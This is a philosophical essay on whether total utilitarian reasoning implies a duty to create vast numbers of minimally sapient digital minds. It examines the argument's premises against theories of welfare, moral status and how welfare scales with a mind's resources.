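# Is there a duty to create as many minimally sapient minds as possible?

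## The question and the argument for a duty to create minimal minds

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, give the obvious examples of a person deciding whether to have a child and a society setting its policies on procreation. People may one day face such choices about digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, whether engineers copy them from brains or design them from scratch. Anyone able to run digital minds could choose how many there are and what they are like.

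A mind is sentient if it has experiences, in particular ones that feel good or bad. It is sapient if it has higher capacities such as self-awareness and acting for reasons, whether or not it is also sentient. A minimal mind has just enough capacity to count as sapient and uses no more resources than that requires. If such a mind can have a good life and needs almost no resources to run, a familiar kind of utilitarian reasoning seems to lead to a duty to run as many of them as our resources allow, though most people think there is no such duty.

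### A computer with three uses

Suppose someone owns a computer with 1,000,000 units of capacity. She can leave it idle, fill it with humanlike minds that all differ from one another, or fill it with minimal minds.

| Use of the computer | Minds | Capacity per mind | Welfare per mind | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Humanlike minds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
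| Minimal minds | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The figures are fictional, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody knows how much capacity a mind of either kind would need, or how to score their lives on a common scale. Suppose also that the choice affects nobody else: the power is free, the owner has no other use for the machine, and the minds inside it neither help nor harm anyone outside. In this example, a humanlike mind has 500 times the welfare of a minimal mind but uses 1,000 times the capacity. A unit of capacity therefore yields half a unit of welfare when used for humanlike minds and one unit when used for minimal minds.

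### Welfare, moral status and the total view

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. It can be positive, zero or negative, and the scores in the table cover whole lives, not moments. A life at zero is neutral. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* describes a neutral life as one that contains either nothing good or bad for the one who lives it, or equal amounts of good and bad. The minimal minds in the example have lives just above zero, which are barely good.

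The result depends heavily on where zero lies on the welfare scale. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that adding up welfare across lives makes sense only relative to a zero point. Suppose the owner has set zero too low, and a life she scores at 1 is actually neutral. Every score then falls by 1, which reduces the humanlike total only from 500,000 to 499,000 but the minimal total from 1,000,000 to 0. If her scores are too high by 2, the minimal total is −1,000,000, and leaving the machine off would be better than creating the minimal minds.

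Moral status is a separate notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having it if and only if that being matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, contrasts a person with a painting. I might have a duty not to destroy either, but only the person matters for her own sake. The formal analysis in *Moral Status* ties the notion to obligations about how to treat the being, so someone may grant a running minimal mind as much moral status as a human being and still hold that nobody had a duty to start it running.

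A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in who exists and how many. The number that matters is how many ever exist, as Greaves notes, so a mind that ran for a while and then stopped still counts. The simplest such theory is the total view, on which the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of welfare:

Value = N × Q

Here N is the number of individuals and Q is their average welfare. On the total view, a world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 are equally good, since both contain 1,000 units of welfare. It makes no difference on this view whether welfare goes to an existing person or a new one. *Population Ethics* gives the example that creating a new person at level 100 does more good than raising an existing person from 1 to 100, because the first adds 100 units and the second only 99.

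The idea is old. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, thought that many utilitarians had overlooked the question of numbers. He argued that population should grow past the point where average happiness is highest, until population times average happiness is greatest. He also thought it arbitrary to exclude the pleasure of any sentient being, so his principle is not limited to humans. C. D. Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, described the consequence in terms that fit computers surprisingly well. He wrote that we can influence "the number of minds which shall exist" and that, if utilitarianism is true, we have a duty to increase a community's numbers whenever this raises total happiness at all, even if the average falls. Broad thought this plainly wrong. Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, also considers Sidgwick's population rule an error.

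In Broad's example, though, the existing members of the community lose happiness to make room for newcomers, and one might object for their sake alone. Nobody loses anything when the owner fills an idle computer. So agreeing with Broad about the crowded community is not by itself a reason to reject a duty in the owner's case.

### Better, a reason, a duty

Broad moved directly from what would increase the total to what one would have a duty to do, but that inference involves three claims.

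The claim that it is *better* if the minimal minds run is about outcomes, and it could be true even if nobody could choose between them. The claim that the owner has a *reason* to run the minds is about her. It means that something counts in favour of her doing it, though something else may outweigh it. The claim that she has a *duty* to run them means that she would act wrongly by leaving the machine idle. The first two claims can be true when the third is false. If a healthy woman gives a kidney to a stranger, the outcome is probably better and she had a reason to do it, yet few of us would think she had acted wrongly if she had kept it.

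Greaves also distinguishes these steps. If adding a happy person makes an outcome better, she writes, then presumably we have some moral reason to add one, but other reasons may easily override it. That reason alone does not establish an obligation, though one would follow from maximising consequentialism, on which an act is right only if it brings about the best outcome open to the agent. That theory may well be false. She adds that many people reject even the weak claim about reasons. The abstract of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Parfit's population puzzle (2008) also separates the question of whether extra happy creatures can make the world better from the question of whether anyone has a moral obligation to have children.

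### The six premises

With those distinctions in hand, the argument for the duty looks like this.

1. A minimal mind can have a life that is good for it.
2. Each running instance of a minimal mind counts in full.
3. Minimal minds yield the most welfare for given resources.
4. More total welfare is better, however it is spread.
5. The good in a life is a reason to create the one who would live it.
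6. We must bring about the best outcome we can.

Therefore, we must create as many minimal minds as possible.

In the owner's case, premise 1 means that the number in the last row of the table is positive. Under premise 2, she can multiply it by a million, even if the minds are all copies of one another. Premise 3 is the claim that no other use of the capacity would do as well. It follows by premise 4 that creating the million minimal minds gives the best outcome she can reach. Under premise 5, the good in those lives gives her a reason to create them, and under premise 6, she is required to do so because that outcome is the best.

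A strict maximiser could leave out premise 5, since premises 1 to 4 and premise 6 already yield the conclusion. It is listed separately because much of the resistance to the argument is to this premise. Many people accept that we should do the best we can for those who exist, and object only to the idea that the good a merely possible being would enjoy could oblige us to do anything. If premise 5 were left implicit in the word "best", it would be hard to see which premise they reject.

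The conclusion also reaches further than the example, in which the owner already has a computer and nothing else to do with it. A duty to create as many minimal minds as possible would cover the resources that people now spend on other things, including one another, so premise 3 has to hold against those uses as well. That is a large empirical claim, and it depends on how welfare scales with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the greatest total welfare would come from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster.

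### What does not follow from cheap minds alone

Suppose engineers prove that a minimal mind fits into one unit of capacity. Nothing follows from this alone about what the owner of a computer with a million units should do. If the life of each such mind is slightly bad, at minus 1, filling the computer produces a total welfare of minus one million. If each life is worth 1 but a million identical instances count as one life, filling it with identical minds produces only one unit of welfare. And if nobody has a reason to create a being for its own sake, she need not create any of them for theirs.

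People who write about digital minds sometimes overlook this. The forum post *Digital minds are most of what matters* starts from the claim that such minds, if possible, would probably be cheap to create in enormous numbers, and concludes that their expected welfare makes all other welfare "a rounding error". That may be a good argument for taking their interests seriously if they are going to exist, but it isn't yet an argument for creating them. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* is more explicit about the missing step, premise 6. It says that, given total utilitarian views on which we must create as much value as possible, there are very strong reasons to create large numbers of super-beneficiaries, Shulman and Bostrom's term for beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare.

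The total view supports maximising total welfare, not the number of minds. In the owner's case, the same choice does both. But if each minimal mind had a welfare of 0.4 instead of 1, a million of them would total 400,000, and the thousand humanlike minds, still at 500,000, would be the better choice. This is why Sidgwick's rule concerns the product of population size and average welfare. *Population Ethics* also warns that the total view need not favour the largest population in practice.

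The same arithmetic can favor minds that aren't sapient at all. Some minds might feel pleasure but have no self-awareness and never act for a reason. If each needs half a unit of capacity and has a welfare of 0.6, the computer can hold 2,000,000 of them, for a total of 1,200,000. On the total view, the owner should then run these instead of the minimal minds. Sapience affects the total only through how much welfare a mind can have and how much capacity it needs, so premise 3 must also hold when minimal minds are compared with minds too simple to be sapient.

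### The view that creating them is at most permissible

On the common opposing view, the owner has no duty to fill her computer with minimal minds and may leave it idle. It leaves open whether filling the computer would be permissible or wrong. People defend this view in different ways, and some defences support much less of it than others.

The most direct one denies premise 5. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, the owner may have to treat a minimal mind well once it is running, but until then there is no one for whose sake she should start it. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if we have duties only to existing people, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we may have a duty *not* to create them if existing people would suffer as a result. Many who think this way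 also hold that there is strong reason not to create someone who would have a bad life, a combination called the procreation asymmetry. Knutsson denies both premises 4 and 5, holding that adding beings never makes things better in itself and that we have no reason or duty to create a being for its own sake.

A second defence accepts that the outcome would be better and that the owner has a reason to bring it about, but denies premise 6. Greaves mentions two limits on duty that non-consequentialists accept: constraints on what we may do in pursuit of the good, and prerogatives to give our own concerns extra weight. Prerogatives are most persuasive when doing good requires a large sacrifice. They therefore give little excuse to the owner, whose machine is idle and whose power is free, but a much stronger one to someone told to give up everything she has for the sake of minimal minds.

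Other critics deny premise 4 because they think quantity cannot make up for quality. If average welfare is what matters, a thousand lives at 500 are better than a million lives at 1. Anyone who accepts premise 4 must be prepared to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population of barely good lives is better than a large population of excellent ones. But rejecting premise 4 for this reason may still leave the owner with a duty to run the humanlike minds instead.

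Denying one of the first three premises has the same drawback. If copies do not count in full, contrary to premise 2, the owner can make each mind slightly different. If large minds are more efficient, contrary to premise 3, she should build large minds instead. And if a minimal mind cannot have a good life, contrary to premise 1, there is presumably a slightly more capable mind that can, and the argument applies to that mind instead.

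## What a minimally sapient mind is and whether its life can be good

Premise 1 requires only that a minimal mind could have a life that is good for it. This would be true even if most such minds were miserable and nobody yet knew how to build a happy one. Whether a minimal mind could have a good life depends on what sapience involves and what makes a life good for the one living it, and philosophers disagree about both.

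### Sentience without sapience, and sapience without sentience

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) discusses sentience and sapience as two possible grounds of moral status. A being might have both, one or neither.

A rock is neither sentient nor sapient, and we may crush it without concern for the rock. A mouse is presumably sentient but not sapient. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that it is wrong to hurt a mouse without a strong enough reason, and that the same would be true of a computer program that could feel pain, even if it had no language. An ordinary human adult is both sentient and sapient. A sentient program with sapience like an adult's would have the same moral status as a human being.

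An artificial mind built quite unlike a brain might be sapient but not sentient. It might reason, plan and talk about itself, yet have no experiences. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call such a being a "sapient zombie" and leave open whether it is possible and whether it would have any moral status. In *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, Ladak (2023) similarly asks whether sentience is necessary for moral standing or merely sufficient.

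A minimal mind is sapient by definition, but it may or may not be sentient, and its life may be good or bad. A mind that is aware of itself and acts only to escape a discomfort that always comes back is sapient, but its life is bad. Another mind might do small sums on request, know that it is doing them, and neither enjoy nor mind it. If nothing in its life is good or bad for it, its welfare is zero, and the total welfare of a million minds like it is also zero.

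Designers would have some influence over whether a mind's life is good. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that engineered minds could be happier than we are. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, and no single meal gains it nearly as much, so evolution selected more strongly for intense pain than for intense pleasure. Engineers would not have to reproduce that imbalance, though a mind copied from a human brain would presumably inherit it.

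That helps premise 1, which is only about what is possible. But the owner has to know that the minds she makes have good lives, and asking them may not help. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) advises against making minds that will probably suffer, even if they would be glad to have been made, since a designer could have built in the gladness.

### How low the bar might lie

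Bostrom and Yudkowsky give human infants as an example of beings that don't meet the criteria for sapience, and great apes as animals that might have some of its elements. By that standard, a minimally sapient mind has to be more intelligent than an infant, so it might need a large share of the resources a human brain needs.

Other accounts of acting for reasons set a much lower bar. Many philosophers think that to want something is just to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that on accounts of this kind even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs. A thermometer might qualify too. Daniel Dennett excludes it by attributing beliefs and desires only where this explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Self-awareness might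 also be easy to achieve, if a program has it whenever it keeps a record of its own state. Anyone who thinks sapience matters morally will probably require more than that, but there is no agreement on how much more.

The bar for sentience is no clearer. A sentient being must at least be conscious, meaning it has experiences of some kind. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argued that a tiny network of neurons can satisfy each of the leading scientific models of consciousness. If consciousness arises from recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to where they came from, two connected neurons are enough. If it arises from neurons firing in synchrony, three are enough. Some models identify conscious states with patterns of activity that stabilise for a few hundred milliseconds while neurons compete, and seven neurons can produce such patterns.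 Perception can guide action with only two components, as in a thermostat, which has a sensor and a switch.

Size alone does not seem to make a brain conscious, since a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no likelier to be conscious than a chain of three. Requiring complexity does not exclude small networks. Tononi and Edelman proposed a measure based on whether a network contains a cluster of neurons with only loose connections to the rest and a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues describe a network that meets this criterion with nine neurons, in three groups of three with weak links between the groups. Each neuron's state consists of some number of bits. The three neurons in a group settle the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on. They therefore agree on all the bits in under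 200 milliseconds, however many there are, so there is no limit to how rich the repertoire can be.

Some theorists accept the result and attribute a faint consciousness to every such network. Herzog and colleagues then ask whether two conscious three-neuron systems, once wired together, have one consciousness, two, or several overlapping ones. The owner of the computer would need an answer before she could calculate anything that depends on how many minds she has.

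The three authors, however, think recurrence and complexity are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and they propose the small networks as a test that any adequate theory must pass. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that the theories, or literal readings of them, could be wrong. They think a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation.

The argument rests on our unwillingness to call two neurons conscious, which is not a proof. But accepting that two neurons can be conscious would do little to support a duty to create minimal minds. The models concern consciousness in general and do not establish whether a small network feels anything pleasant. Even if a seven-neuron network did enjoy itself, it would not be sapient, so on the total view it would only be an alternative to minimal minds as a use of the owner's capacity.

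### What a good life would take

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. On some theories, pleasure is a way of feeling, either a distinctive sensation common to all pleasant experiences or a dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in loudness. A minimally sapient mind would then need sentience to have a good life, and its sapience would contribute nothing directly to its welfare. If it felt mild pleasure for as long as it existed, its life would be good.

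On the rival theories, an experience is pleasant because the one who has it wants to have it. This explains how a hot bath and a difficult crossword can both be pleasant though they feel nothing alike. It also makes it more plausible that anything with desires can feel pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a large language model with stored sentences recording what the agent has observed, wants and plans. They suggest adding a step after each action in which the model estimates how far the action has promoted the agent's overall goals. On Schroeder's theory that pleasure is the representation of an increase in net desire satisfaction, an agent with that step might feel pleasure. A minimal mind could perhaps include such a step. But it is hard to believe that a sentence reporting progress is what hedonists value, and if a theory of pleasure implies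 that it is, that may be a reason to doubt the theory.

Desire satisfactionists think a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what it wants. Shulman and Bostrom observe that engineers could build minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If a mind had only this desire, it would never lack anything it wanted, and its owner could run a million minds just like it. On the simplest version of the theory, each of them would have everything a good life requires.

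Most of us feel that this is too easy, and philosophers have proposed requirements that would exclude such a wish. Some count only desires for states of affairs that essentially involve the one who has the desire. A wish about the stars fails that test, but a wish to press a red button once would pass, and an engineer could create a mind with that wish and supply the button. Others exclude unreasonable desires, like those of a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require the mind to endorse its desire, perhaps by wanting to have it, or to have a suitable psychology around it, including a tendency to feel joy or stress.

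Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could probably meet requirements like these, since a virtual world could supply love, knowledge and company to minds that wanted them. That may be true of digital minds in general, but a mind that can love, or form desires about its own desires, may need more than the minimum capacity for sapience. Each requirement could therefore increase the resources needed for a good life.

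The mind's desire must also be of the right kind. Suppose I leave the last slice of pizza out of politeness. I did what I was most motivated to do, yet I seem to have made a small sacrifice. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, follows Sumner and Heathwood in concluding that we benefit from getting things that attract us, not merely things we are motivated to get. Mogensen takes attraction to involve a positive emotion or something like one, so on this view the mind must be glad about the stars, or at least disposed to be.

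That mind's wish came true before it did anything, so the mind never needs to act on it. If it wants nothing else, it counts as acting for reasons only because of what it would do if the stars began to run out.

It is also unclear how much welfare this mind would have. Shulman and Bostrom note that the standard construction defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, and this mind has no others. Some methods avoid the problem by weighting every agent's preferences equally, but these might count a thermostat as much as a person. Neither approach supports the owner's score of 1 for each minimal mind.

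Objective-list theorists hold that things such as knowledge, achievement and friendship are good for us even if we neither want nor enjoy them. A minimal mind could have knowledge if a true belief formed by a reliable method is enough. Achievement would be harder for it to attain. Shulman and Bostrom discuss an account by Hurka and Tasioulas on which the value of an achievement depends on how far it results from practical reason, and a minimal mind has very little of that. Friendship requires company and a shared past, which a mind alone in one unit of capacity would not have.

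Perfectionism is a less demanding version of the theory. It holds that a being's life is good if the being develops the capacities that make it the kind of thing it is, so a cat's life is good if it develops a cat's capacities. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft and adds each new skill to a growing library. A minimal mind would have few capacities and might perfect them quickly, which would make a good life easy for it to reach. But perfectionism alone does not determine whether a perfected minimal mind has a lot of welfare or hardly any.

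### Welfare without consciousness

If wanting and knowing do not require experience, a sapient zombie might have a good life on two of these three theories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this. They defend a principle called Simple Connection, on which a being is a welfare subject (it has a welfare level) if and only if it can possess at least one of the things that make lives go well. If satisfied desires are among those things, and a being without experiences can have them, that being is a welfare subject.

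They support this with a thought experiment about a creature that behaves exactly like a human being but feels nothing. The creature is then given a single unchanging experience, a uniform white visual field. If its satisfied desires and achievements did it no good before, the white field should not change that. They think a constant background of mild pleasure should not change it either. They conclude that a being does not have to be conscious for good things to benefit it. They add that a person's life can improve during dreamless sleep if something she wants comes about.

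Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that Simple Connection needs an argument and that the intuition behind it supports only a weaker claim. He agrees about the white field, because it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but he thinks the creature with constant mild pleasure is a welfare subject. Its achievements still don't seem to benefit it because its pleasure has nothing to do with them. If a machine instead wanted to help us, succeeded, and felt satisfied at having succeeded, we would readily judge that its life had improved. Veit adds that health is plausibly a good thing to have and a plant can be more or less healthy, but we don't infer that plants have welfare.

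The sleeper still counts as a welfare subject if welfare requires only the *capacity* for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a being could then have this capacity all its life, never use it, and still count as a welfare subject. Veit accepts this implication. He imagines scientists who duplicate a human being, keep the duplicate frozen and destroy it five years later without waking it. He thinks the duplicate was a welfare subject with a welfare of zero.

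Mogensen takes a position between these two. He grants that any being that can possess a welfare good is a welfare subject. But he counts only desires backed by positive emotion, which lets him exclude corporations even though they arguably have aims of their own. He then argues that emotions can occur without consciousness. In experiments by Berridge and Winkielman, thirsty subjects poured and drank different amounts depending on whether they had been shown happy or angry faces, too briefly to notice, yet they reported no change in how they felt.

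Mogensen recognises that such weak reactions cannot tell us much about welfare, so he turns to an example from Shelly Kagan. On a distant planet there are robots that have no experiences but make art, have friends and raise families. A scientist catches a small one and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong for the scientist to continue, and that the robots matter because they are agents. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but he thinks we are responding to the robots' emotions. Corporations may also be agents, and nobody reacts this way to breaking one up.

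Mogensen's diagnosis seems right, but it weakens the example as evidence. We find it very hard to imagine a mother pleading desperately without imagining that she feels desperate, and he concedes that we should therefore not put much weight on our reaction. The human-like creature with no feelings raises a similar difficulty, so the argument for welfare without any experience is weak. Premise 1 is much easier to defend if the minimal mind is sentient and enjoys getting what it wants, whatever we should do about minds with only a tiny chance of feeling anything.

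Emotion may itself require substantial resources. Mogensen notes that, on a range of theories, emotions involve representing the state of one's own body, so a minimal mind might need a body, or at least a model of one. He worries, however, that such theories are too closely tied to biology.

A being might also matter morally without having welfare. David Chalmers imagines creatures that are conscious and have serious intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill any number of them for a trivial benefit to others. Mogensen suggests that if these creatures have no emotions at all, we may owe them respect even though nothing can benefit or harm them. If minimal minds were like that, a million of them would add nothing to total welfare, but their owner still might not be free to delete them.

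### Whether any present AI system qualifies

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think there are good reasons to believe that some existing AI systems have welfare. Their main example is a group of language agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that their arguments are not conclusive, and they are less sure that a language model on its own has welfare, because its desires may not be stable enough.

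*Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) contests this, arguing that the leading versions of hedonism, desire satisfactionism and objective-list theory do not imply that current systems can have welfare, and that we have strong reason to doubt that they can. Veit holds that AI systems will become welfare subjects only when they become sentient. Philosophers are divided even about future machines. *AI rights will divide us* reports that in a survey published in 2023, 39% of respondents considered it possible that future AI systems could be conscious, and 27% considered it implausible. An agent that planned better than the residents of Smallville would not settle the matter, since the dispute is about whether such an agent could enjoy anything.

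### Moral status as a threshold or by degree

Even if a minimal mind can have a good life, how much that life counts may depend on the mind's moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a common view that animals have some moral status because they have experiences, and that human beings have a higher status because they are also sapient. They also mention an alternative view, on which moral status has no degrees and we should save a human being before a bird because the human being has more at stake. A minimal mind's low welfare score already reflects how little it has at stake, so on this second view its life should not be discounted further.

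Kagan (2019) argues that moral status comes in degrees. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he holds that we should weight each of a being's interests by the being's moral status, which depends on its psychological capacities and potential. Others say that human beings have a "full moral status" that nothing can exceed. One way to develop this view is to set a threshold above which everyone's interests count equally.

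We can see the difference in the owner's case. Give the humanlike minds a weight of 1 and the minimal minds a weight of *w*:

Humanlike minds: 1,000 × 500 × 1 = 500,000

Minimal minds: 1,000,000 × 1 × *w* = 1,000,000*w*

If minimal sapience reaches the threshold, *w* is 1 and the minimal minds are worth more in total. If status comes in degrees, *w* is presumably lower, because no sapient mind has fewer capacities than these. The minimal minds are then worth more only if *w* is above 0.5, and at 0.1 they are worth 100,000. The total view has no such weights, so anyone who adds them is revising premise 4.

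But leaving the computer idle is not the best option at any positive weight. A good life remains good when we discount it, and 100,000 is more than nothing. Degrees of status may give the owner a reason to run humanlike minds instead, but not to run no minds at all.

Minimal minds can have full moral status only if the threshold for it is low enough. Bostrom and Yudkowsky attribute full moral status to a sentient system whose sapience is similar in kind to a normal human adult's, and a minimal mind would probably fall short of that. If the least sapience is enough, a designer who wants as many beings with full moral status as possible should create minimal minds, since giving them more capacity would not raise their status. But a sentient mind that was very slightly simpler would have only the status of an animal, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference in sapience could matter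 so much.

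## Whether many small minds yield more welfare than fewer large ones

Premise 3 holds in the owner's case only because, in her table, a humanlike mind uses 1,000 times the capacity of a minimal mind but has just 500 times the welfare. Nobody knows whether real minds are like that. The premise depends on how fast welfare rises as minds get larger and use more capacity, and there is little evidence about that.

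### Tiny minds, giant minds and minds like ours

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a range of minds, from ones like an insect's, or even a thermostat's, up to superintelligent ones with more computing power than today's whole human population. Larger minds take more resources to build and presumably matter more. Tiny minds are therefore the better choice if welfare grows more slowly than the resources required, and giant ones are if it grows faster. If it grows more slowly, Shulman and Bostrom add, insects may already have far more total capacity for welfare than humans do, and minimal digital minds would take priority over both. Sebo makes a related argument about insects and AI systems.

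Most of us would probably like minds about the size of ours to produce the most welfare from given resources. Shulman and Bostrom find this conclusion suspicious because it would require a threshold, or a sharp change in how welfare scales with resources, right around the size of our own minds. Evolution did not select brains for turning energy into welfare, so it would be surprising if ours were the ideal size for it.

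They do allow that welfare per unit of resources might more naturally peak near human size if our concept of welfare is anchored in human experience or human nature. Suppose the best things in life are love, friendship and knowledge, in roughly the form we know them. A tiny mind could not have them. A mind a thousand times larger than ours might have better friendships, but perhaps not a thousand times better. Welfare per unit of resources would then rise until a mind was large enough for these goods, and fall afterwards. The peak would be near human size because we would have measured every mind by what is good for us.

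This reply depends on the human-centred account. If, as perfectionists hold, a being's life is good to the extent that it develops the capacities of its own kind, then human beings have no special status. If instead everyone's welfare depends on the same list of goods, there may well be a peak, but it will be at the mind that needs the least computation to have those goods, which need not be much like a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a lot of our cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as anyone else. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, adds that the cerebellum contains a large fraction of our neurons but is mostly irrelevant to having a mind, and that people born with a single cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He thinks that leaving out what a mind doesn't need might reduce the computation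 to a tenth, possibly less.

The owner's minimal minds contain nothing superfluous, by definition, but nobody has trimmed her humanlike minds. If a humanlike mind could keep its welfare of 500 on 100 units of capacity instead of 1,000, her machine would hold 10,000 of them. Their total welfare would be 5,000,000, five times that of the minimal minds.

### When the smallest minds are best

Let R be the owner's budget and w(c) the welfare of a mind that costs c. She can run R/c such minds, so:

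Total welfare = (R / c) × w(c)

Since R is fixed, the best size is the one that maximises w(c)/c, the welfare per unit of cost. As an illustration, let w(c) be c raised to some power a. When a is below 1, doubling the cost of a mind less than doubles its welfare. When a is above 1, doubling the cost more than doubles it. With a budget of 1,000,000, the totals are:

| Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total if a = 0.5 | Total if a = 1 | Total if a = 1.5 |
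|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 31,600 | 1,000,000 | about 31,600,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured *a*, and the choice depends heavily on its value. The owner's original figures correspond to an *a* of about 0.9. If *a* were 1.1, a humanlike mind would have a welfare of about 2,000, and a thousand such minds would have about twice the total welfare of a million minimal minds.

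The table also assumes that a mind of the smallest size already has a welfare of 1. But a barely sapient mind might have almost no welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of capacity is the threshold of sapience, that welfare is zero there, and that each further unit adds 1, so that w(c) = c − 1. Minds of size 1 then total 0. The machine can hold about 990,000 minds of size 1.01, but each has a welfare of 0.01, so they total only about 9,900. Minds of size 2 total 500,000, and minds of size 1,000 total 999,000. Larger minds do better because the first unit of every mind produces no welfare, which takes up a million units with a million minds but only a thousand with a thousand minds. The owner would therefore get less total welfare from minds just above the threshold than from larger ones.

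Even with diminishing returns, minds of the minimum size would not produce the most welfare. If welfare starts from zero at the threshold and then rises as the square root of c − 1, total welfare peaks at 500,000 with minds that use 2 units each, which is still small but twice the minimum size.

So a minimal mind can be the best choice only if its welfare is already above zero at the threshold. Welfare might jump when a mind becomes sapient. Suppose that minds below the threshold have no welfare, that a mind at the threshold has a welfare of 1, and that each further unit adds a half. A mind of 1,000 units then has a welfare of 500.5, almost exactly the figure in the owner's table, and minimal minds are the best use of the machine.

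If welfare doesn't jump at the threshold of sapience, minds slightly too simple to be sapient must have positive welfare too. If, from these simpler minds upward, welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, then minimally sapient minds yield more welfare than larger ones for the same resources, but the simpler minds yield even more. The owner should then create whatever needs the fewest resources to feel any pleasure at all.

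Premise 3 therefore requires welfare either to jump at the threshold of sapience or to grow more slowly than resource use above it. Slow growth is enough only if we compare minimal minds with larger ones and ignore simpler ones. For minimal minds to yield more welfare per unit of resources than both, welfare must jump at the threshold and not grow too fast after it. But a jump exactly at the threshold of sapience seems as suspicious as a peak exactly at human size. On some theories of welfare, certain goods, such as achievement, require acting for reasons and so become available only with sapience. But a mind that can barely act for reasons can barely achieve anything, so we would expect the value of its achievements to start near zero. And if hedonism is true, sapience does not directly add any welfare, so it is hard to see what would produce the jump.

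### Faster minds, and people

A bigger budget can buy a faster mind instead of a bigger one. Shulman and Bostrom think that a digital mind could probably run thousands of times faster than a human brain, and that if it lived thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, we should count the subjective years. They cite Robin Hanson's estimate that, up to speeds well beyond the human one, doubling the speed would take nearly twice the hardware. Twice the cost would then buy twice as much life, which is the case where a is 1. The owner could therefore run one small mind a thousand times as fast instead of a thousand small minds, with about equally good results on the total view. Running more minds becomes the better option as speeds approach the limits of the technology, because each further increase in speed becomes more expensive.

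If resources are scarce, premise 3 must also hold when the alternative is helping people. Minimal minds could each use much less energy than a person and still yield less welfare per unit of energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human being alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. If these were minimal minds and each had a five-hundredth of a person's welfare per month, those 120 months would contain only about a quarter as much welfare as the human month.

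It is also unclear how much cheaper digital minds would be. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little argument that digital minds will cost less to keep at subsistence than human beings, beyond the falling price of hardware. It calls the lower cost a common assumption in speculation about the future and suggests checking the evidence.

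Above subsistence, a person who already has a lot may gain little from having more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, in an economy made vastly richer by digital minds, people might get at least 90% of the benefit of having all the resources from just 0.01% of them. If so, nearly all the resources would yield more welfare elsewhere. Bostrom was less confident in an earlier essay, "Astronomical Waste" (2003). As *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out, he thought that such a world might contain new ways for human beings to reach very high levels of welfare by using a lot of resources, in which case the benefit of extra resources would diminish more slowly than we might expect.

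### What animals can tell us

We cannot yet compare the welfare of digital minds of different sizes, but a similar question arises for animals, and one approach there is to count neurons. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, reports that several writers influential in the effective altruism movement have endorsed neuron counts as a rough guide to how much an animal matters. He lists some advantages of the counts: we can measure them, at least in principle; they correlate to some extent with cognitive abilities that plausibly bear on moral standing; and using them is clearly better than giving animals no weight at all.

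If welfare and the resources a mind requires were both proportional to its number of neurons, a would be 1 and the size of minds would make no difference. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human being about 86 billion, so about 1,200 mice would have as much welfare as one person and require the same resources. Anyone who relies on neuron counts in this way therefore assumes that the comparison in premise 3 is at best a tie.

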